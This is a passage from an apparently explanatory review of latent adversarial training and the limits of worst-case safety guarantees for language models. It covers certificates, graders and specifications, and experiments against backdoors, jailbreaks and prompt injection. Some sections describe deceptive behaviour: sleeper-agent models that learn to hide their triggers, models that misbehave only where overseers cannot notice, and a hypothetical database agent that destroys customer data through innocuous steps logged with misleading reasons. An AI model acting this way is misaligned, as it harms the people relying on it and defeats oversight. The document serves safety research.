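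This guarantee applies to squared error averaged over prompts. It does not cover every individual input or establish that the model's outputs are acceptable. A large language model also violates most of the proof's assumptions. It has many layers, its attention is not linear, its inputs are words rather than normally distributed numbers, and its training does not start from the special weights that the proof requires.

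The experiments on six real models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, test a penalty, suggested by the formula, that makes the singular values of the embedding matrix more even. They keep ε at 0.05 throughout, so they do not test the prediction about ε. The table compares continuous adversarial training without and with the penalty. It shows the percentage of *GCG* gradient attacks that succeeded and the percentage of the model's answers that a judge preferred to those of a reference model.

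| Model | GCG success, without penalty | GCG success, with penalty | Win rate, without penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6 | 16.4 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 | 7.6 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 | 16.8 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness. The large gains in usefulness for Vicuna and Mistral support this, but no model improved on both of these measures. The versions with the penalty also weighted the adversarial part of training at 0.1 instead of 0.5, which could by itself make a model more useful and less robust. Varying the penalty's strength on two of the models had no consistent effect.

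The experiments provide evidence that training on edited embeddings protects real models from attacks through text. Training without the penalty cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 84.6% to 12.6%. But the theorem's explanation for that protection is still largely untested.

### One step of attention

A gradient search can also be reliable on a function that is not concave. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, includes an example. It gives each token $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then takes a weighted average of the tokens' values $v_j$:

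$$h(s)=\frac{\sum_j v_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the values $v_j$ are fixed and each score $s_j$ can vary within its own interval. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, notes that the slope of the output $h$ in $s_j$ is the weight of token $j$ times $v_j-h$. A gradient search therefore raises the scores of tokens with values above the current output and lowers the scores of those with values below it. It can stop only when all these scores have reached the ends of their intervals.

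Let $\lambda$ be the output at that point. The sum $\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j-\lambda)$ is zero there, and no other allowed scores can make it larger, because every positive term is already as large as possible and every negative term is as close to zero as possible. An output above $\lambda$ would need a positive sum, so $\lambda$ is the global maximum.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, calculate this maximum without a search. After sorting the $K$ tokens by value, they need to check only $K+1$ combinations of scores. For pixel changes of up to 0.03, using the exact maximum in a verifier raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8% in a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. On synthetic attention problems, the method certified 18% of cases with four tokens and none with 32 or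 more.

In a real transformer the scores do not vary independently. Each score is a product of a query, computed from the token receiving information, and a key, computed from the token supplying it. When both the query and the key can vary, and each of their numbers has its own interval, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. Ataei also proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always bound the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range once the score can move by a moderate amount. LAT usually limits the overall size of an edit rather than each number separately, and the general question remains open for limits of that kind.

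With the query fixed, the exact worst case is again easy to compute, so Ataei could check an ordinary search against it. The tests covered all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. In all 2,880 cases compared, a local search from several starting points found the worst case almost exactly. This is good evidence that search can work well on parts of a trained language model. But only the exact solution could show that the search had missed nothing, and no such solution exists for a whole model.

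### Certificates for embeddings and activations

Recent certificates for language models cover only small changes. When the query can also vary, Ataei certifies one attention head at a time, against changes to the activations that head reads. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the embeddings and follows the set of possible activations through the network.

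| Certificate | Model | Largest change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of one head (Ataei) | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 0.1% of each token's length | Typically overestimates the worst case by 0.9% of the output's range |
| Output of one head (Ataei) | GPT-2 small | 2% of each token's length | Typically overestimates it by 21% |
| Positive or negative label (Zhang and Huang's team) | BERT-tiny | 0.002 per number | Label certified for 95% of inputs |
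| Next token (Zhang and Huang's team) | GPT-2 small | 0.002 per number | 90% certified against the 20 likeliest tokens, 40% against the full vocabulary |
| Most-attended token in one layer (Zhang and Huang's team) | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | 0.0005 per number | 41% certified, at about 45 minutes per input |

The changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest embedding of a different token. The certified region around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt, not even one that differs by a single word. Zhang and Huang's team also certified much larger sets that span five paraphrases of a sentence, but only for the attention pattern in the first layer of BERT-tiny.

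The results for a model's final output are not complete proofs either. To get through several layers, the method uses a linear approximation and adds an allowance for its error. The team estimated that error by sampling and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor (2 for GPT-2). They also have a proven limit on the error, but on a small test network it was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate. Their attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, which is encouraging but does not prove that none exists.

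*BlockCert* (2025) works with a larger model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, but certifies only selected parts of it. Its bound for the whole network depends on unproven assumptions about the layers, and it explicitly claims no guarantee for all inputs.

Certificates that cover real changes to text can instead come from randomised smoothing, which tests a detector on many randomly altered copies of a prompt. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to a detector built on GPT-4o, and the resulting certificate covers about two token substitutions on average. The method works on a far more capable model than GPT-2 because it needs no access to activations, but the certificate does not cover added text of unlimited length.

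The certificates for a label or next token show that an output stays the same, not that it is acceptable. If GPT-2's most likely next token begins a harmful answer, certifying that this token will not change does not make the answer safe. Developers would first have to judge the original answer, and a certificate for one token would not cover the rest of it.

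## The missing test for acceptable behaviour

The third premise of the argument for a guarantee is that the adversary's loss counts every unacceptable behaviour as a failure. Even a perfect search would miss a catastrophe that the loss doesn't count. Nobody has a reliable test for whether behaviour is acceptable, so developers who use LAT substitute losses they can compute. These losses mostly concern particular pieces of text, whereas alignment claims concern what a model is trying to do and the effects of its behaviour.

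### What the loss measures

The simplest stand-in is the likelihood of a harmful answer that somebody wrote beforehand. Let $H$ be the set of all unacceptable answers to a prompt $x$. Developers want this total to be tiny:

$$P_\theta(H\mid x)=\sum_{y\in H}P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Targeted LAT works on one term of the sum, the probability of the chosen answer $\tilde y$. Suppose a message that tricks a neighbour into revealing a bank password can be worded in 1,000 equally likely ways, with a total probability of 0.6. Eliminating one wording would leave a total probability of 0.5994.

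Real training does much better than this, because different wordings rely on many of the same weights. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model by training it on documents, then tested it with multiple-choice questions. A standard method reduced its accuracy from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A loss on one kind of text can therefore change quite different outputs. But the premise requires the loss to account for every unacceptable behaviour.

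A second stand-in compares two answers. In the backdoor experiments, the adversary minimised the DPO loss with the labels flipped, so that the harmful answer $\tilde y$ took the place of the preferred one:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_{\theta,\delta}(\tilde y\mid x)}{P_0(\tilde y\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_{\theta,\delta}(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$P_{\theta,\delta}$ is a probability under the edit and $P_0$ is the starting model's probability. The constant $\beta$ is positive, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the probability of the harmful answer relative to that of the harmless one. If an edit halves the probability of the harmful answer but divides that of the harmless one by 100, the adversary's loss falls even though the model has become less likely to give the harmful answer. The loss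 also does not depend on the probability of any third answer, however dangerous.

The remaining option is to have another model grade the output for harm. Sheshadri and colleagues used graders only to measure their results, but some attacks on language models use a grader's score to guide the search.

All of these losses score text, but the same text can be acceptable or unacceptable. A coding assistant that reports "all the tests passed" is deceptive if it knows that they failed, but only mistaken if it misread the results. Corrigibility is also hard to judge from text, because a model that promises to accept correction may still resist when someone tries to correct it.

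### A harmful plan without a harmful sentence

Consider an AI agent that looks after a company's databases. Over 11 days it takes four actions and records a reason for each.

| Day | Action | Recorded reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep backups for 7 days instead of 90 | Storage is expensive | Older copies disappear |
| 2 | Combine backup warnings into a monthly report | Staff ignore frequent alerts | Nobody sees a warning until day 30 |
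| 3 | Leave the customer table out of nightly backups | The table is moving to a new system | The last copy dates from the night of day 2 |
| 11 | Delete the old customer table | The move was due to finish on day 10 | No copy remains, because the last one expired on day 9 |

The move never took place, and the agent knew this. An honest administrator could have written every line of the log, and all four actions would have been reasonable if the move had gone ahead. A grader that scores each action separately might give them all harm scores close to zero. Adding up the scores would not help much, because the harm comes from the order of the actions and from a fact about the new system that is missing from the log.

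Developers could use the whole log as the harmful output in targeted LAT. But the published method compares the model's output with a fixed text, while an agent chooses later actions after seeing the results of earlier ones. Gradients also cannot pass through a company's real database. Developers could instead train the agent on a prompt showing that the move is unfinished, with a refusal to delete the table as the desired output. That would probably prevent this plan, but only because somebody had anticipated it.

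An agent that develops other AI systems could do harm that is even harder to see, because its code and reports could all look normal. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a deceptive model that has to search for a good policy and chooses a search method likely to produce policies that share its aims.

### How often graders are wrong

Graders make many mistakes even when requests are plainly harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues graded attacks with StrongREJECT, a tool designed to avoid mistaking failed attacks for successful ones. After checking answers by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it graded as successful may be false positives. The published figures may therefore understate the robustness of their LAT models.

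*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this problem on a larger scale, running five attacks on four open models and collecting 6,642 answers that a version of StrongREJECT had marked as harmful. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the other way round, but its counts and its description of the scores support this reading.) The paper then tested four other graders on a set that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, they did only slightly better than chance.

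Graders may still be useful on ordinary outputs, because every answer in this set had already triggered one grader, StrongREJECT, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The set also excluded any harmful answers that StrongREJECT had marked as safe. Such misses matter more than false alarms for a worst-case claim, because a missed harm can make the claim false, while a false alarm wastes training effort. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites other work suggesting that misses are easy to produce. In one study, optimised attacks could make graders classify all of the harmful outputs as safe.

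False alarms also accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ answers is:

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

With $f=0.1\%$, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 10,000 attempts almost always produce one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that much of Best-of-N's apparent success came from such errors.

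This affects how to interpret the LAT model's 94 failures under inpainting in Hu and colleagues' tests. With 1,024 attempts per behaviour, the grader would need a false-alarm rate of only 0.27% to produce that figure. However, the same model almost never failed under Best-of-N or direct sampling, which made nearly as many attempts, so the grader evidently did not flag refusals at random. It could still have been less accurate on answers to the inpainting prompts, and only human labels would show how many of the 94 failures were real.

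Using a grader's score as the training loss would make the grader's errors more damaging. The adversary could raise the score by finding harmless outputs that the grader flags, and training could lower it by teaching the model to produce harmful outputs that the grader misses. GCG-REINFORCE, one of the attacks in the audit, already optimises against a grader in this way. Targeted LAT's fixed answers avoid this problem but cover less.

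### Whether there is a right answer to grade against

So far we have assumed that a careful person could say whether an output was harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the safety goals are ill-defined. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small, measurable change to the image makes the classifier choose the wrong label. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers have used another language model to decide which outputs are harmful, which makes the definition circular. A defence that used the same grader internally and blocked whatever it flagged would be perfectly safe by definition, even if the grader missed real harm.

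Human judgement does not fully solve this. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise have trouble telling whether instructions for building a bomb would work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not have to decide whether outputs would work, because they judged whether the model was complying with a harmful request. They counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. That standard is sensible for testing refusals, but it does not measure how dangerous the result is.

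Developers also set different rules for their models. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some robustness benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even when the developer never trained the model to avoid it. A poor score then reflects a disagreement about what the model should do, and is weak evidence of how well the model resists attack.

Rando and colleagues list training against attacks on latents among the defences whose security nobody can analyse formally. They also acknowledge an opposing view, that resisting jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than classifying images under attack, because a language model should never give certain answers, while a classifier must be able to give every label in the right context. This is plausible for instructions to make a nerve agent, but it does not apply to the database agent, because deleting a table is part of its job.

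### Outputs that no input could cause

Unlike ordinary testing, LAT raises the question of whether a model has behaved unacceptably if the adversary forces a bad output with an edit that no input could cause.

The example in *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) of a model that must never write "kill" shows why the answer cannot always be yes. In simplified form, the last layer scores each token by multiplying the activations $r$ by a list of numbers $u$ that belongs to the token. The adversary can add $c\,u_{\text{kill}}$ to the activations, which changes the score for "kill" to:

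$$u_{\text{kill}}\cdot(r+c\,u_{\text{kill}})=u_{\text{kill}}\cdot r+c\,\|u_{\text{kill}}\|^2$$

When $c$ is large enough, "kill" will normally be the most likely token. The edit would work even on a harmless model, so its success shows only that the word is in the vocabulary. A model could resist the edit only by losing the ability to write "kill", even when a programmer asks how to kill a stuck process.

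An edit in the middle of the network is harder to interpret. Jermyn's comparison with intrusive thoughts suggests that the model fails only if it acts on the thought. But a network has no clear boundary between thinking and acting, and the size of the edit doesn't provide one. A commenter on Jermyn's post imagined a model in which one activation becomes very large when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. A strict size limit would stop the adversary from switching that activation on, even though switching it on would reveal a real failure.

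Strictly, a worst-case claim is about inputs, so misbehaviour in a latent state that no input can produce does not make it false. The Alignment Research Center discusses networks that check their own activations for consistency, which suggests a simple example. Suppose a model computes a yes-or-no value from its input, computes it again in a later layer, and misbehaves only if the two results differ. The results match on every input, so the model is safe, but a latent adversary can flip one of them, and the resulting misbehaviour would count as a failure under LAT.

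Such false alarms do not undermine the third premise, which requires only that the loss have no false negatives, but they do make the fourth premise, attainability, harder to satisfy. Excluding all impossible states would avoid this problem but bring back the original difficulty. For the RSA-2048 model, the adversary would again have to find a state that a real input produces, and the relevant inputs contain the factors.

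An edit that puts a model into an impossible state can sometimes still be evidence about deployment. Mishra and colleagues recount that Anthropic found almost no unsafe responses from Claude 4.5 in standard safety tests. Steering that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested increased unsafe behaviour, to 8% in one trial. A model in real use might also lack that awareness, so the edit could stand in for a real situation. But the edit could also have disturbed the model in some unrelated way. Mishra and colleagues warn against inferring from successful steering that a prompt would have the same effect. They prove that even a steering vector chosen to match a real prompt's activations at one token will almost surely fail to match them at the next. The result is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use.

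### The specification objection

Formal verification also needs a test for acceptability, because a proof needs a precise statement of what to prove. In a 2018 post, Christiano wrote that the lack of such a test looked, at first sight, more like a fatal flaw than the difficulty of the proofs did. A commenter argued that a central lesson of AI safety is that nobody can write down a good specification of what people want.

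The post had already suggested three ways round the problem, none of which Christiano considered satisfactory alone. The first is to train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. This model can be very slow, because developers need it only during verification. They could then use it to produce a fast model with the same reliability. But somebody would still have to establish that the slow model is right about unfamiliar cases.

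Amplification is meant to help with that. Suppose developers have a trusted model of one person's judgement. If the overseer consists of many copies of that person working together, the developers also have a trusted model of the overseer. They can use it to verify a stronger model, build a stronger overseer from that model, and repeat the process. The first step still needs a guarantee from another source. Christiano hoped that this guarantee would be easier to obtain for a weak model or a narrow range of questions, or that the process could begin from a simple, explicit core of reasoning without a person.

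The commenter thought this might work in principle but would require too many resources. Verification methods usually assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, and a worst-case guarantee might need far more queries than training does. Christiano replied that a slow specification should only somewhat increase the resources needed for verification. The number of queries might also be manageable if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard, for example if every model has a close neighbour with the property. The commenter agreed that resource requirements were not a clear obstacle in every case. Neither claimed to have a specification.

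Christiano's third suggestion is the closest to LAT. Developers would take a checker that recognises catastrophes and extend it to judge whatever the adversary is allowed to offer, including stand-ins for real inputs. For LAT, the checker would have to judge a prompt $x$ together with an edit $\delta$. Write $C(x)=1$ if the model acts catastrophically on a real input, and $\tilde C(x,\delta)=1$ if the extended checker flags the pair. A guarantee would need two things:

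1. If $C(x^*)=1$ for some deployment input $x^*$, then $\tilde C(x,\delta)=1$ for some pair that the adversary may use.
2. Some useful model has $\tilde C(x,\delta)=0$ for every such pair.

Current LAT checks only the output, so it flags the last-layer push towards "kill" in every model. If the adversary is allowed to make that edit, this violates the second condition. A better checker would ignore the push, because the edit itself supplied the word, but would flag an edit that switched on a "factors found" signal and led the model to choose something harmful. To tell these apart, it would have to identify what each edit represents. Nobody has built such a checker, and Christiano expected it to support a subtle statistical conclusion instead of an ordinary certificate.

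### An imperfect detector, and a model that knows about it

The Alignment Research Center is more hopeful about specifications. Its method for estimating rare failures assumes a catastrophe detector, which the Center admits it doesn't know how to build. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each action of the stronger one. The weaker system would get more time, could question the stronger one and run its own experiments, and would flag anything it did not understand.

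This detector would not have to be very good. Suppose a deceptive model mistakes a test for real use once in a million tests and then tries to cause a catastrophe, and the detector flags one in a thousand of these attempts. The detector would then flag the model once in a billion tests. That could still be enough for the Center's method, as long as the detector flags harmless models even less often.

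The plan fails if the detector cannot recognise some catastrophes and the stronger model knows which ones. Hubinger describes a similar case, in which a model learns to predict what its overseer will consider unacceptable. One such model could use the prediction to behave well and another could use it to misbehave only when the overseer would not notice, yet the two might produce identical outputs in every test.

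Hubinger requires a model to be verifiably acceptable because an honest model gives developers no grounds for a guarantee if the overseer cannot tell it from one that exploits the overseer's blind spots. Hubinger's scheme therefore depends on transparency. LAT's loss contains no term for the model's aims, so two models with different aims would get the same score if their outputs matched under every allowed edit.

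The Alignment Research Center proposes asking whether an action looked harmless because it was harmless or because the model chose it to look that way. Its researchers think they are more likely to fail at estimating rare events than at finding a useful specification, so they have not made the detector a priority. Their optimism about finding a specification has therefore had little testing.

### Tests that a program can run

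Rando and colleagues recommend working on narrow problems with formal definitions. Filan introduces Redwood's research on reliability as a case where no computer program can define failure, but some conditions are simple enough to check in code. For example, a program can easily check whether an agent sent an email to an address outside an approved list. Rando and colleagues cite unauthorised emails as an attack whose success researchers can measure directly, although the tests usually take place in simulated environments.

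The simplest case is a single token. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies the event that a model's top-scoring next token is a particular one. No grader is needed, and a closely related quantity, the token's probability, is something a gradient adversary can raise directly. If that probability is at most $p$ in every state that the model can reach while writing, a union bound covers a whole answer of $T$ tokens:

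$$P(\text{the token appears})\le Tp$$

If $p$ is one in a billion and $T=1{,}000$, the risk is at most one in a million per answer. The third premise holds by definition for this predicate.

This does not make the other premises true. Even estimating the probability of such a simple event is a research problem. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports experiments on transformers with only one to four layers.

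Most events that code can check are also harder to train against than a token. A program that inspects sent emails returns only yes or no, so a gradient search has no slope to follow. Developers would need a smooth substitute, such as the likelihood of the command that sends the email, and would have to show that it covers every way of sending one.

If a program can recognise a failure quickly, developers can usually prevent it more easily without training. They can remove a forbidden token from the choices at every step, or have a mail server reject unapproved addresses. These rules hold for all inputs if the software enforcing them works. A trained guarantee is more useful when a run-time check takes too much computation or when blocking an action could itself be dangerous, and the Alignment Research Center mentions both cases. A system controlling an aircraft, for instance, may have no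 safe action to fall back on if its chosen action is blocked.

A narrow rule requiring a recoverable copy of every table before any deletion would have made the software refuse the database agent's command on day 11. But an agent trying to do damage could alter the customer records gradually until every backup contained the errors. The company could add a rule against that, and the agent could look for another method that the new rule did not cover.

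Hubinger hoped developers could remain competitive while using advanced machine learning only where it is clear what behaviour is acceptable. In those settings, a narrow predicate could support a guarantee about a specific kind of harm. But general-purpose assistants and agents also do work for which nobody has written such a predicate.

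## What experiments show about failures nobody trained against

Nobody can write a test for every failure, so an adversary is most useful if training against it also removes failures it never found. Researchers can check this by planting a failure in a model or holding back a type of attack, then testing whether the failure remains or the attack still works after training that used neither.

These tests differ in how much the adversarial training left out. In some, it left out only the particular prompt and included similar ones. In harder tests, it left out the method of attack, the trigger for a backdoor or an entire kind of harm. A worst-case claim about every input would require the training to protect against all of these.

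### Earlier results with ordinary adversarial training

In 2022 Redwood Research tried to make a system that would never fail at one deliberately simple task (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. The researchers counted the new sentence as a catastrophe if it introduced or worsened an injury. They trained a classifier to reject such sentences, and the language model kept writing sentences until the classifier accepted one.

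The team then attacked the classifier in three ways. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that it failed to recognise, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors rewrote other sentences using a tool that suggested which words to change. These attacks produced about 19,000 examples for further training.

On ordinary stories, the adversarial training made no measurable difference. About 2.4% of the language model's unfiltered sentences contained an injury. A classifier without adversarial training cut this to about 0.003%, and the final classifier cut it to 0.002%. Each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious sentences in the test set, which is too few to show a difference between them.

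Adversarial training helped, even against an attack it had not used. Classifiers trained on the first two kinds of attack took longer to fool with the third. But contractors could still fool the final classifier in only about twice the time they needed for the original. While the team was collecting examples, the average time per success rose from 13 minutes to 22. A claim that a classifier never misses an injury is false if one person can find a miss in half an hour. Sentences that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of these weaknesses were probably there from the start.

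Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), later gave a less positive account of the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had originally aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as it could tell, and fell short. The rewriting tool had seemed to make attacks ten times faster in a trial with one contractor, but only about twice as fast in follow-up experiments. The contractors had also been finding fairly weak failures, while Redwood's own researchers could find more egregious ones. The attack that the final classifier had withstood for twice as long was therefore weaker than the paper suggested.

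Many of these failures were probably ordinary errors by a small model (304 million parameters). The backdoored Sleeper Agents models of 2024 came closer to a malign failure. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their harmful behaviour could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards the answers people prefer) and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in testing but still had the backdoor.

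An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a model misbehaves on 99% of prompts that contain its trigger, and on 2% of prompts that don't, because it recognises the trigger imperfectly. An adversary that doesn't know the trigger finds only the failures on prompts without it. Training can fix those failures by removing the behaviour or by making the model better at recognising its trigger. Both bring the measured failure rate to zero, but a model that has only become better at recognising its trigger still misbehaves on 99% of the prompts that contain it.

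### Planted trojans and held-out attacks

LAT might avoid this problem, because an adversary that edits activations could switch on the harmful behaviour without the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested this by planting backdoors, which they call trojans, in three kinds of model. They then trained the models on clean data using ordinary adversarial training (AT), LAT or random edits to the activations. For the text models, AT edited the embeddings. The random edits were as large as LAT's, so comparing the two shows how much of any benefit from LAT comes from the adversary's search.

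The image classifier had eight trojans. Four responded to a small patch pasted onto the picture, and the other four to a natural feature that some pictures already contained. The team also attacked the classifier with 18 of the 20 methods in a standard suite, leaving out two because they resembled the attacks used in training.

Each training run produced a series of models, some more accurate on ordinary images and others more robust. Casper and colleagues compared the best trade-offs between the two, known as the Pareto frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The area under the frontier summarises how good the trade-offs are.

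LAT increased this area by 68% more than AT did for both the held-out attacks and the patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare the two methods' improvements and do not measure the share of attacks stopped or trojans removed. For example, if AT had increased the area by 10 units, a 68% advantage would mean that LAT increased it by 16.8.

The 1.5% is probably the most relevant of the three for alignment because it concerns natural-feature triggers. A natural feature is part of the scene, just as an event that might set off a misaligned model, such as the publication of the factors of RSA-2048, is part of the world the model observes. A patch is an artificial mark, more like a secret keyword. LAT had almost no advantage over AT on the natural-feature triggers.

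For text classification, the team used Redwood's injury task, where ordinary adversarial training had fallen short, with Redwood's data and the adversarial examples its contractors had written. LAT, which searches the activations instead of the embeddings, did only slightly better than AT, by 1.1% on the contractors' examples and 1.0% on planted trojans.

The results for text generation depended on the training data. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in Llama 2 7B twice, using a different dataset each time. Each trojan linked a keyword to a nonsensical reply. LAT removed the trojans better than AT on one dataset and worse on the other. With some settings and stopping times, AT, LAT and the random edits all strengthened the trojans, so this effect does not require an adversary.

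AT also backfired on images, leaving most models less robust to the held-out attacks than they were before the training. Training against an adversary that covers one kind of change well can therefore make a model less robust to other kinds.

These comparisons rely on information a real developer would not have. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to edit by looking for high accuracy and robustness, and they could identify the best trade-offs only by testing the models on the trojans. Developers who don't know the trigger could not run that test, so they might choose one of the settings that strengthen the backdoor and have no way of noticing.

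### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

The strongest evidence that LAT can remove a hidden behaviour comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who trained five backdoored models using DPO, both with and without LAT. They scored the models' answers with a reward model, a network that gives safe answers higher scores. The table shows average scores for four of the five models. The last column gives the score on prompts without the trigger, for comparison.

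| Trigger | Trigger present, before training | Trigger present, DPO alone | Trigger present, DPO with LAT | No trigger, DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

When the trigger was present, every score in the table was negative after DPO alone, and LAT raised them all. After LAT, three of the four models scored higher with the trigger than the original model did without it. LAT lowered results on a broad knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

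On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone made the backdoor stronger, with a score of about −12.7. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the defender approximate triggers that another team had reconstructed. These did not help DPO on this model, but with LAT the score rose to 2.4.

The last two columns of the table suggest that the backdoors were not completely removed. All four models still scored lower with the trigger than without it, and for ILoveAppleJuice the difference was almost four points. The backdoors may not explain all of the difference, because a strange string at the end of a prompt might make any model's answer worse. The scores are also averages, so we cannot tell from them how often a model still gave a harmful answer.

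The defenders didn't have the trigger or use the backdoored models' own harmful answers, but they had other examples of similar harm to guide the adversary.

In a separate experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether unwanted abilities stay removed. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then retrained each one on two examples of the forgotten material, up to 20 times. Retraining closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the model trained to forget and the original without LAT, and 59.9% with it.

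The recovery was larger in some cases. The model that LAT had brought down to 26.9% on biology questions scored 55.4% after retraining on two examples. Two examples cannot contain that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Retraining changes the model, so this doesn't show that any *input* would have brought the knowledge back. But it weakens the claim that LAT eliminates the source of a behaviour, which would be the best reason to expect protection against unknown inputs.

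### New attacks on familiar harms

Most other tests keep the kind of harm the same and change the attack. Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary edited only activations and embeddings, so the adversarial training included no text attacks. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of GCG fell from 19.7% for the original model to 0.9% for the trained one, and PAIR's fell from 8.9% to 3.3%. The success rate of an attack that writes the start of the model's answer fell from 48.8% to 6.8%.

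This is real transfer from edits that no user could make to prompts that a user could write. It is less clear how much of it comes from LAT. Ordinary refusal training had already reduced the success rate of the last of these attacks to 13.5%. The final model also combined LAT with training on edited embeddings, and the Llama 3 experiments did not separate their effects. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that worked as attacks, and the released model later did badly against inpainting.

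*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less successful attempt to use continuous edits to defend AI agents against prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. The standard defence trains a model with DPO on examples of injected text that follow fixed templates. Chen and colleagues added ten adjustable embeddings to each example, used gradients to adjust them so that the model was more likely to obey the injection, and then trained the model to ignore the strengthened injection. They tried three positions for the embeddings and two search lengths on Llama 3.1 8B.

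| Training | Search steps | Successful injections (%) | Score on a hard knowledge test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1 | 46.5 |
| Fixed text only | – | 1.8 | 46.7 |
| Edits at random positions | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 |
| Edits at random positions | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 |
| Edits between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 |
| Edits between sentences | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| Edits at the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 |
| Edits at the end | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 |

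None of the six versions did better than training on fixed text. Longer searches gave more protection but also reduced usefulness more, and at worst the score on the knowledge test fell by almost half.

This is only indirect evidence about LAT, because Chen and colleagues edited only the embeddings and not the inner layers. The test also favoured the baseline, because it used fixed injections much like those in the baseline's training data. The baseline failed 85% to 95% of the time against three stronger attacks that adapt to the model. Chen and colleagues did not report results for the continuous versions against those attacks, so the continuous versions might have done better.

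Chen and colleagues then replaced the gradient search with a language model that wrote up to 240 injections for each training example and kept the most effective. This reduced the success rates of the three stronger attacks, none of which had appeared in training, to 24–32% with the same DPO loss and to 7.0–12.3% with a new loss designed for prompt injection. An injection counted as a success only if all nine automated judgements rated it as one. This rule agreed with human labels on all 1,024 answers the team checked.

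The three attacks were partly familiar, because they also used language models to write persuasive text. A test with images was further from the training data. Chen and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, on the text injections and then attacked it with instructions written on pictures. None of the three versions of this attack succeeded, even with 1,600 attempts per case. The same attacks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time on the undefended model and on one trained with fixed text.

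Training against an adversary can therefore protect a model against a kind of input that the adversary never used. In this case the adversary wrote real text, and in both settings the model had to avoid the same behaviour, obeying instructions from an untrusted source. The attacks that still worked on agents often presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In such cases it is also less obvious which instructions the agent should ignore.

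### Training without any harmful examples

Protecting a model against a kind of harm that was missing from training altogether is harder. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested this by running LAT on only 66 statements about personality instead of on harmful requests. The model learned to agree with 45 statements describing traits such as cooperation and following rules, and to disagree with 21 describing traits such as malice and flattery. The adversary edited the model's activations to make it give the wrong response.

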